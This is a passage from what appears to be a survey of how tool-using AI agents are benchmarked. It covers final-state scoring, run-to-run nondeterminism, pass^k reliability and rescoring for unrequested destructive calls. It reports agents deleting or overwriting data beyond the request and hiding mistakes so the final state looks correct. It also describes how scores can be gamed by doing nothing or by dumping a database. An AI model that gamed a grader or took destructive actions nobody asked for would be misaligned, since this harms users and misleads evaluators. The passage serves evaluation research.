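| τ²-bench, telephone | assertions | passes unless an assertion covers it | passes |
| WorkBench | identical databases | fails, with a side effect | passes |
| AppWorld | assertions and no unintended changes | fails | passes |
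| ToolSandbox | milestones and no minefields | depends on the events specified | fails if a minefield covers it |
| BFCL multi-turn | matching state and reference results | fails | passes within one turn |

### Permanent mistakes that leave no trace

Scorers compare only the fields that the simulator stores and the benchmark's makers selected. Let $c(s)$ be those fields in state $s$. A run with final state $s_T$ and goal state $g$ passes when $c(s_T) = c(g)$. Two runs that differ only in other ways get the same score, even if the difference would be serious for a real user.

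A later action can remove the evidence of an earlier one from the final state. WorkBench, for example, has functions for sending and deleting emails. If a model sends a customer list to the wrong person and then deletes the email, the row may disappear from the simulated database, but a real recipient would still have the message. Similarly, a payment followed by a full refund can leave both balances unchanged, even if the account holder missed a rent payment in between.

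An agent can do permanent harm without changing the database, for example by reading out another customer's address. τ-bench's second mark requires certain information to appear in the agent's messages but doesn't penalise additional information. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the required answer is text copied directly from the database. An agent that prints the whole database passes those tasks, although in a real company this would be a serious data breach.

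A final-state check can also miss whether the agent got permission. τ-bench's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward of 1 as necessary for a successful conversation, though it may not be sufficient. They keep the check because it is fast and was already hard enough for 2024 models.

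Zhu and colleagues advise testers to compare irrelevant parts of the environment as well as relevant ones, for example by including files that should stay the same. This catches lasting damage outside the task, such as an unrelated file that the model deleted by accident, but misses anything the model has repaired or hidden by the end.

A simulator could keep those traces in a log that the model can't edit. Every email sent and every file deleted would add a line, so the log for the second run with the budgets would include an extra deletion. But a scorer that required the whole log to match would reject harmless alternative routes, and the final-state check would lose its main advantage over a reference sequence. A log of only the actions that users can't undo would be a better compromise, though someone would still have to decide which actions belong in it.

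### Passing by doing nothing

When the correct outcome is an unchanged database, a model that does nothing also passes. τ-bench deliberately includes such tasks. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules, and the agent should refuse.

Zhu and colleagues found that these tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. A trivial agent could reach 40% if it also printed the database to pass some additional tasks.

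The airline set has 50 tasks, so 19 require no change and 31 do. This makes it possible to work out more from a published score than the percentage alone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests many models with the same agent software, reports these results on the original airline tasks:

| Model (2025) | Score | Tasks passed | Fewest failures on the 19 no-change tasks | Possible passes on the 31 other tasks |
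|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 27 | 0 | 8 to 27 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 30% | 15 | 4 | 0 to 15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 5 | 14 | 0 to 5 |

The first three columns come from the leaderboard, and the last two follow from Zhu and colleagues' count. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 that it could have passed by doing nothing. Unless those runs broke down for technical reasons, it changed records that it should have left alone. For someone worried about irreversible actions, those changes probably matter more than the 10% pass rate. Claude Opus 4.1 could have passed anywhere from eight to 27 of the 31 tasks that needed a change.

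WorkBench also gives credit for doing nothing. About 18% of its tasks require no action, such as a request to cancel meetings on a day that has none, so a model that never acted would score about 18%. That is higher than Mixtral's 16% and the zeros of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 when those models had all 26 functions.

A benchmark should keep tasks in which the agent is right to change nothing. Without them, it would reward only action, and an agent that approves every refund could score very well. Refusing an insistent customer also takes more skill than returning an empty message. The benchmark should report these tasks separately from those that require a change and include an agent that does nothing as a baseline. A scorer could also require the agent to explain why it refused.

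Barres and colleagues avoided the problem in their telephone tasks by automatically checking that each task stays unsolved until every step of the solution is done, so an agent can't pass if neither it nor the customer acts. The later corrections to the airline and shop tasks mostly fix goal states that were wrong, which is a different problem.

### When the goal state is wrong

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports τ-bench tasks whose reference calls break the benchmark's own rules. In one shop task, the reference exchanges an item for the identical item, although the rules require a different option. In an airline task, the reference issues a 150-dollar certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allow this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wants neither. An agent that correctly refuses to issue the certificate fails the task because its database lacks the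 certificate.

Such errors can reverse the meaning of a score for the cautious behavior that matters when actions cannot be undone. They are common in the original airline set. Princeton University's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks and offers a version with the other 26. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software, notes that the 2024 repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date.

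Cuadron and colleagues released corrected versions of both task sets. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, adopted many outside corrections for the third version, τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. These corrections fix wrong expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten the scoring. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models through debate, counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. Scores from before and after the corrections are therefore not directly comparable.

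A final-state check also affects what researchers can infer about the causes of failure. Cuadron and colleagues measured how much the numbers of state-changing and read-only actions differed between runs and reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional difference in state-changing actions multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, which would lower a 50% success rate to about 4%. For read-only actions the factor was 0.81, which would lower the same rate only to about 45%.

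They conclude that failures cluster at state-changing steps, which make up 14 to 18% of all steps, and recommend asking the user to confirm each one. The advice is sensible, but the statistics partly follow from the scoring rule. τ-bench passes a run only if the final database matches the expected one, so an extra change will almost always fail the run. An extra lookup can't change the database, though a misleading lookup might well have caused the wrong change. The analysis shows where errors affect the score, which may be several steps after the model went wrong.

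### The cost of building an environment

A final-state check needs a complete environment with data, working functions and a goal for each task, which limits how many tools a benchmark can cover. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests conversations involving 1,827 tools and uses a language model to judge whether each request succeeded. The best agent resolved 69.6% of single requests but completed only 39.8% of whole conversations. The tools return saved or simulated responses, and the paper does not claim that wider coverage gives it better models of state or more reliable answers.

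*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the final-state check and uses more realistic environments. Its benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks across 32 applications. Some run on live services, while others use real open-source programs in isolated containers, so the tester can, for example, set up a course with dozens of students and reset it afterwards. Each task has its own marking script, which can look up the correct answer during the evaluation if that answer changes over time, as with a company's current shareholders. This avoids the problem that changing answers caused for some output checks.

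Li and colleagues argue that fixed rules applied to the final state are more reliable and reproducible than a language model's judgment of the run. This is hard to dispute when the test is whether a file still exists. But a language model that reads the whole run could detect that the agent deleted and recreated the file, which a script that checks only the final folder would miss.

### Scores in 2026

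Models have improved a great deal on the older tasks, but the newest environments are still difficult:

| Test | Date | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 61% |
| τ-bench, airline | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 35% |
| τ²-bench, telephone | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% |
| Toolathlon | 2025 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6% |
| τ³-bench, banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | about 25% |
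| Toolathlon | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 61.7% |

The rows from 2024 are out of date. When Sierra announced τ³-bench, it compared text agents with voice agents and reported a score of about 85% for text agents with reasoning. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model had the best result on τ²-bench's telephone tasks in tests by Artificial Analysis in June 2026. The model's Toolathlon score comes from Agentpedia, a website about AI models, which took it from Anthropic's documentation.

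Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a page for running the benchmark, lists 375 tasks, including the new banking ones. In the banking tasks, the agent must find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents and then take actions such as freezing a card or opening a dispute. Giving GPT-5.2 the exact documents it needed raised its score only from about 25% to 40%, so failure to find the right rule doesn't by itself explain most of its failures.

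In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, a newer test by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), models build the customer-service agent themselves. Each model gets a company's records, a client to consult and a limited budget, and the finished agent then serves simulated customers. The best set-up, with Claude Opus 5 as the builder, passed 23.9% of these conversations. That figure measures the agents the model built, so it is weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5 would handle a booking itself.

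A score can also depend on how crashed runs are counted. *MAD-OPD* says that τ²-bench by default leaves out runs that fail to execute, including those that crash because of a malformed call. If 10 out of 100 runs crash and 72 pass, the reported score is 72 out of 90, or 80%. A run in which the agent deletes a record and then crashes would be left out, even though a real customer would have lost the record.

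Simulated customers also cause some failures. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40% of the shop conversations they examined and critical errors in 12%. On the telephone tasks, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, they found errors in 16% and critical errors in 6%. If a current agent fails 15% of its conversations, customer errors at those rates could account for a large share of the failures.

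## Repeated runs: how far scores vary and whether sampling can be disabled

Xu and colleagues turned sampling off for every model they tested in 2023. Testers can't always do that now, because some models have no temperature setting. Where the setting exists, a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same output twice, and it makes some reasoning models perform worse.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

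Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, the result rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

A language model's probabilities come from very long sums of this kind. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to batching. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the server splits up the sums. The number of other requests can therefore change the rounding, although their content doesn't affect the answer.

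The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With new routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

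Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also attribute the variation to rounding, but they say parallel threads change the order of operations. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because a model's ordinary calculations give the same result every time if the batch is the same. In the lab's experiment, fixing the order across batch sizes was enough to remove the variation, which supports its view.

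Rounding changes a greedy choice only when the top two tokens have similar probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A shift of that size would almost certainly not change the office assistant's choice between `2025` at 0.60 and `2026` at 0.30, but it might change a choice between tokens at 0.46 and 0.45.

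Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, so they reach many points where two tokens are nearly tied, and one changed token affects everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 percentage points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model and 1.71 for a Qwen model of similar size that doesn't reason first. Both fell to nearly zero when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format.

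A `delete_file` call with no reasoning before it has few tokens, so it has few chances to change between runs. The same call is more likely to change when it follows several thousand tokens of reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities directly and also found that shorter answers are less affected.

Making output repeatable slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the improved repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open system for running models, and *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another method. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore still follow the 2023 instruction, but whether a customer of a commercial service can do so depends on how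 the provider runs its servers.

### Which models still have a temperature setting

Kovalenko and Redchych report that Claude's API accepts no temperature setting, so they had to remove the setting from BFCL's software before testing Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, notes that OpenAI's o1 also has no temperature parameter, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users can't set one for GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 models did accept a temperature setting. *3DCodeBench* (2026) ran three of them at temperatures from 0 to 2 and gives 1.0 as the documented default.

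*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), however, reports a temperature of zero for all 14 models it tested on BFCL, including the GPT-5.6 family and five Claude models up to Sonnet 5. Those Claude models are older than the ones Kovalenko and Redchych used, so Anthropic may have removed the setting in between. The testing software may also have dropped a setting that the service didn't accept. All of these reports come from users of the services, and a provider can change the rules with each new model. A zero in a configuration file doesn't prove that the request contained the setting or that the service accepted it, so a tester should check both.

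Researchers cannot always fix the random seed instead. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a study of failures in tool use, fixed it wherever providers allowed, but Anthropic offered no seed parameter.

Open models can always be run at temperature zero, but their developers often suggest a higher value. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used the developers' suggested temperatures for three models: 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) tested its own model at 0.7 on BFCL and 0.8 on τ-bench, and averaged four runs on τ-bench because the results varied so much.

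### How often a pass becomes a failure

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Of 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o answered 88 correctly at least once but only 44 correctly all ten times. Its text varied across the ten runs on every question. When they ran a small Llama model on their own processors without the usual speed-ups, its output was identical every time. They could only guess why the commercial services' output varied, but their guess is consistent with the later experiment on batching.

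Those models are old and used no tools. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts by tool-using agents to fix 500 real software bugs, running the full set ten times for each combination of model, agent software and temperature. Within a single combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread. At that setting, Qwen3-32B fixed between 19.8% and 25.2% of the bugs, depending on the run.

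In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. If the change had been a permanent deletion, whether the user lost data would have depended on a trivial difference in wording.

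Kovalenko and Redchych provide the closest evidence on tool calls. They ran models twice on BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations, the second time with labels in the function descriptions that marked destructive functions. The labels made no measurable difference, so the pairs of runs serve as reruns. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.001, and between 22 and 147 conversations changed verdict. These are the two extremes, with two other models for comparison:

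| Model | Passed in first run | Of these, failed in second | Passed only in second | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 561 | 22 | 17 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 393 | 60 | 54 | 114 |
| Qwen3-8B | 331 | 71 | 76 | 147 |

Qwen3-8B's average score rose only slightly, from 41.4% to 42.0%, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. But more than a fifth of the conversations it passed in the first run failed in the second. It passed 260 of the 800 (32.5%) both times. Qwen3-0.6B had the fewest changes, mainly because it passed so few conversations, but 14 of its 37 passes didn't recur.

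Cancellation also complicates comparisons between two versions of an agent. Kovalenko and Redchych use McNemar's test, which considers only the conversations whose verdict changed. If the two versions are equally good, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Chance could easily produce Qwen3-8B's 76 gains and 71 losses. Claude Haiku 5.5 had 84 gains and 49 losses when the tester's software answered its questions instead of ignoring them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.3% of the time.

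Other benchmarks that grade working software show similar instability. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, compared first attempts from two set-ups that were identical up to that point. At temperature zero, the verdicts differed on 113 of 980 tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 68 of 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench moved to a different result band at least once over five runs, including 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1. For every model, the recorded passes were better on average than the reruns. Some of this gap is expected, because selecting passes also selects lucky runs.

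Yagubyan looked at which part of a tool call changes between runs. Six models did 19 office-style tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. The sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the arguments averaged 0.69. Runs with stable tool sequences tended to succeed, but stable arguments didn't predict success, and Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign.

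That conclusion probably doesn't extend to deletions. Many of the differences in Yagubyan's tasks were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization. But the office assistant's worst mistake, deleting the wrong file, is also a difference in an argument. Two runs that both call `list_files` and then `delete_file` have identical tool sequences, even if one deletes the 2025 budget and the other the 2026 budget.

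### Greedy and sampled scores on the same tasks

The effect of sampling on the average score depends heavily on the model. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each agent both ways, and *ToolFailBench* reran one model with sampling. *Scrouting* (2026) did the same for a small model that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. The table gives each study's main score as a percentage:

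| Study | Model | Agent software | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 20.4 | 31.4 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 22.3 | 23.9 |
| *ToolFailBench* | QwQ-32B | its own | 75.5 | 75.6 |
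| *Scrouting* | its search model | its own | 11.0 | 30.6 |

DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for programming, so even closely related models can respond very differently to greedy decoding.

Endless repetition can explain some large gaps between greedy and sampled scores. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), the two differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math but by 12 to 18 points for a DeepSeek reasoning model, which got stuck in loops when it decoded greedily. *ToolFailBench* also found such loops in 34 of 1,000 greedy runs and 22 of 1,000 sampled ones, too few to affect the overall score much.

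The gap in *Scrouting* has a different cause. With greedy decoding, the model returned an answer on only 21% of tasks, compared with 72% for a single sample at temperature 0.9. The answers it did return were better, with 52% of the right files on average instead of 43%. Sampling is clearly the better choice for a search, and the finished system uses it. If each answer triggered a deletion, however, greedy decoding might do less damage because it returns fewer answers, and the higher-scoring setting would be the wrong choice.

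*3DCodeBench* found no clear difference in quality between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 for the stronger Gemini 3 models. Greedy decoding made the smaller models write much more reasoning, so it can be more expensive to run without giving better answers.

A system can also sample several calls and execute only one. Unlike the studies of candidate selection on terminal tasks, *ToolRM* (2025) compares this directly with greedy decoding. A separately trained model chose one of 32 sampled calls. For Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 39.5% to 64.4%. Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points, and the much larger Llama-xLAM-2-32B gained only 2.1.

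### Measured success on every try

Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single try but succeeded on all eight tries for fewer than 25% of them. The agent ran at temperature 0, but the simulated customer ran at temperature 1, so the agent faced a slightly different conversation each time, as it would with real customers.

If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the agent would have completed 2% of them eight times in a row (0.61⁸). The real figure was higher because the agent completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends calculating pass^k for each task and then averaging, since raising the overall success rate to the power k generally gives a different number.

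Newer models still lose a lot when every try has to succeed. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents on automatically generated tasks, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests business workflows that change stored data, and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests financial audits:

| Study | Date | Model | One try | Every try | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LOGIGEN*, τ²-bench shop | March 2026 | LOGIGEN-32B | 81.6% | 56.1% | 4 |
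| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 20 |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 8 |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 8 |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 8 |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 8 |

GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 16 points on single audit attempts but lost to it when all eight attempts had to pass. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent on the business workflows than on the audits, so consistency on one benchmark is a poor guide to consistency on another. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 78.8%, when all three attempts had to succeed.

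Some published figures are too high because of how the researchers estimated them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran each of its 507 tasks 20 times and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks (8.7%). The paper used the shortcut that overestimates pass^k, so a task with 19 successes still counted as 0.36 of a pass.

In the same study, Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but its estimated pass^20 was 17.6%. Consistency is harder than a single success even on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which doesn't test tool use, the top five models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but requiring consistent answers across families of related questions exposed gaps of 7.6 to 80.1 points among the 18 models.

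### Error bars for a score from one try

A benchmark score varies for two reasons. The tasks are a limited selection of everything users might ask, and a model may pass the same task in one run and fail it in another. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ independently chosen tasks and the tester runs each one $m$ times. If $B$ is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks and $W$ is the average variance of a single result within a task, then

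$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{N}\left(B + \frac{W}{m}\right)$$

More runs reduce only the second term. With perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, $W$ is zero, so a rerun gives the same score and no new information about tasks outside the benchmark. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks remains. A model that passes 90 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%, however many times the tester repeats the run.

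The reruns of Qwen3-8B allow a rough estimate of both terms. In 147 of 800 conversations the two results differed, which gives a $W$ of about 0.092 and leaves about 0.151 for $B$. One run then has a standard error of 1.7 points, and infinitely many runs would bring it down only to 1.4. (The real errors are larger, because the 800 conversations are four versions of the same 200.)

GPT-5.2's result in *One Success Isn't Reliability* shows the same limit. Over 10,140 runs, its one-try success rate was 46.3%, with a 95% interval from 43.1% to 49.4%. The interval is still that wide because the runs covered only 507 tasks.

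A tester who only wants the average one-try score and can afford 800 runs should therefore run 800 different tasks once each, if that many good ones exist, rather than 100 tasks eight times. But with one run per task, the tester can't tell a model that always passes the same 90% of tasks from one that has a 90% chance of passing each task. The second model could delete the wrong budget on any request, including one it handled correctly in the test.

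Repeated runs also help to compare two agents on the same tasks. With the typical variation Bjarnason and colleagues found, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points, and 36 for a difference of 1 point. This calculation covers only the variation between runs, so a real gain on their 500 bugs might still disappear on 500 others.

For a user whose assistant will act once, the most useful figure is the average one-try success rate over several runs, measured with the product's settings and given with an error bar that includes variation from the choice of tasks. If the product uses repeatable greedy decoding, one run per task is enough for that figure. A company that handles the same request thousands of times also needs pass^k or, better, the number of successes on each task, because an average can hide a kind of request that fails one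 time in three.

A few runs without a destructive mistake are weak evidence that an assistant won't make one. If it deletes the right file in 20 out of 20 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

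## Re-marking multi-step runs call by call and by human judgment

A run can pass a final-state check even if the model deletes `budget_2026.xlsx`, recreates it and then deletes the right file. Repeating the run doesn't reveal the mistake, because the folder can end up the same every time. Finding it requires checking the calls in the run's record. Several groups did this in 2026, using software, language models or human reviewers, and they overturned many verdicts, changing some passes to failures and some failures to passes.

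### Finding out what each function does

CAREFUL-Bench, the extension of BFCL by Kovalenko and Redchych, rescores saved runs from the calls in them. To do this, its software has to identify which functions are dangerous. BFCL's 128 function descriptions don't help, because none mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays for something.

Kovalenko and Redchych got most of this information by running each function and comparing states. The calls came from BFCL's 800 reference runs, 4,388 saved conversations by six models (which add realistic mistakes), and 2,041 successful trial calls made for the purpose. If any successful call changed the state, they classed the function as one that writes. They repeated each write to see whether the second call changed the state again. The result can be hard to predict from the function's name. For example, `cd` into a named folder is idempotent, but `cd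 ..`, which moves up one level, is not.

The four annotators judged which changes were destructive without seeing one another's answers. The definition covered deleting or overwriting data, reaching other people, moving money and acting in the physical world. Kovalenko and Redchych measured agreement using Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the 49 functions that change something, kappa was 0.75, and all four annotators agreed on 38 of them.

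The two people disagreed with the two language models in three cases. Only the models counted overwriting a file and filing a support ticket as destructive, while only the people counted removing an empty folder. Kovalenko and Redchych put a function on the final list if at least one annotator considered it destructive.

That rule is sensible for a safety check, but it means the list doesn't reliably show which actions are irreversible. The list includes unfollowing someone on a social network, which a user can reverse in seconds. The choice of list changed no ranking, but it greatly changed the counts. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by the first author's own list and 201 by the final one.

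### Unrequested destructive calls

The scorer replays each saved conversation alongside the reference calls. In every turn, it counts how often the model called each destructive function and subtracts the number of times the reference did. If $m_f$ and $r_f$ are the two counts for function $f$, and $D$ is the list of destructive functions, then

$$\text{unrequested destructive calls} = \sum_{f \in D} \max(0,\; m_f - r_f)$$

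A conversation passes the stricter mark if it passes BFCL's own check, contains no unrequested destructive call, and doesn't needlessly repeat a non-idempotent write. For the office assistant, with one reference deletion, this works as follows:

| What the assistant does in one turn | Unrequested deletions | BFCL's check | Stricter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the 2025 budget | 0 | pass | pass |
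| Deletes the 2026 budget and stops | 0 | fail | fail |
| Deletes the 2026 budget, recreates it, deletes the 2025 budget | 1 | pass | fail |

The stricter mark catches the repaired mistake, which does not show in the final state. But the second row also has a count of zero, because the scorer counts calls to a function without comparing their arguments, and the assistant made one deletion when the user wanted one. The run still fails the final-state check, but the total number of unrequested calls leaves out this kind of error, which is the one that would make the user lose a budget.

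On BFCL's 200 base conversations, the two marks gave these results:

| Model | BFCL's check | Stricter mark | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B ranks first under BFCL's check but falls behind both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a smaller model from its own family under the stricter mark. Across the 11 open models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Either mark is therefore enough to tell a good open model from a bad one, but the stricter mark matters when choosing among the best.

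The reversal between Llama-xLAM-2-8B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could be due to chance, since a gap of 6.5 points is about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of 200 results are independent. The evidence that their passes differed in destructive calls is much stronger. Of Llama-xLAM-2-8B's 154 passes, 29 (about one in five) included a destructive call that was not in the reference, compared with five of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 143.

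Models made more unrequested destructive calls when the function they needed was missing. One BFCL category withholds a function, and the right response is to stop until the user supplies it. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 such calls in the 200 conversations of that category, and its score fell from 72.0% to 50.0% under the stricter mark. Granite-3.2-8B made 118 and passed only 1% of the conversations. An office assistant without a rename function might similarly create a copy under the new name and delete the original.

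Some unrequested calls counted as destructive but did no damage, because the label applies to the whole function. BFCL's `echo` counts as destructive because it can overwrite a file, even when a model uses it to create a new file. The simulators also leave out some consequences. Placing a stock order doesn't reduce the account balance, and contacting customer support changes nothing. For functions like these, the label depends entirely on the annotators' judgment.

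### Permission and warning labels

The recorded solution acts destructively in 322 of the 734 turns in BFCL's base category, and it never asks for confirmation first. This is sometimes reasonable, since a user who types "delete this file" has arguably given permission already.

BFCL's scripted user never answers the model's questions, so Kovalenko and Redchych added one who does. If the model proposes a destructive action that the reference also takes in that turn, the user agrees. If it proposes only other destructive actions, the user refuses and repeats the request. The user also repeats the request in reply to an ordinary question. With this user, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose by 4.4 points. The gain came mainly from the 101 conversations in which the user answered something. Of these, 29 passed, compared with 11 before.

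The models' questions were rarely requests for permission. Of the 800 conversations, 712 require at least one destructive call. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six of these with a "yes" before every destructive call, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and the other seven models completed none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted only 178 of the 712. By BFCL's own check, each model passed between 23 and 496 of the 712. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a "yes" before 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls.

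These figures describe the models' default behavior. Kovalenko and Redchych didn't tell the models to ask permission, so the test can't show whether they would follow a rule requiring it. The scripted user's "yes" is also weak protection, because the user checks only whether the function matches the reference, not whether the arguments do. It would approve deleting `budget_2026.xlsx` in a turn where the reference deletes `budget_2025.xlsx`.

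Adding warning labels to the function descriptions changed no model's average accuracy by more than 1.9 points, and none of the changes across the eight models was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls fell for three models and rose for five. For example, they fell from 201 to 193 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose from 366 to 464 for Falcon3-7B.

This result is limited because the models were not told to use the labels, and because the labels followed a preliminary list of 17 destructive functions while the scorer used the final list of 24. Even so, a developer who wants such labels to prevent damage should probably have the application act on them, for instance by pausing before any call marked destructive, rather than relying on the model to respond to them.

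### Calls that the environment rejects

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a run gets before it makes a call that is not executable. A call is executable if the function exists, the arguments are valid, any values it refers to are available, its preconditions hold, and the environment accepts it. The first-error depth of a run with $T$ calls is the position of the first call that is not executable, or $T + 1$ if there is none.

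Two rates follow from it. The fully executable rate, $q$, is the share of runs without a rejected call. The recovery rate, $r$, is the share of the remaining runs that still succeed. If $s$ is the success rate of the runs without a rejected call, then

$$\text{overall success} = q\,s + (1 - q)\,r$$

For example, an assistant might try to remove a contact by passing a phone number to a function that needs the contact's ID. The environment rejects the call, so the assistant searches for the number, finds the ID and removes the contact. The run succeeds, but its first-error depth is 1.

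Llama-4 Maverick was an extreme case: it wrote a plan and followed it without checking it first. In 200 BFCL conversations, only 10 runs had no rejected call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded. The fully executable rate is 10/200 = 0.05, the recovery rate is 138/190, or about 0.73, and overall success is (10 + 138)/200 = 0.74. More than nine in ten of the successful runs included a rejected call.

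When a language model checked the plan before the agent acted, far fewer calls failed:

| Model | Plan | Runs with no rejected call | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | unchecked | 47% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | checked | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | unchecked | 35% | 93% |
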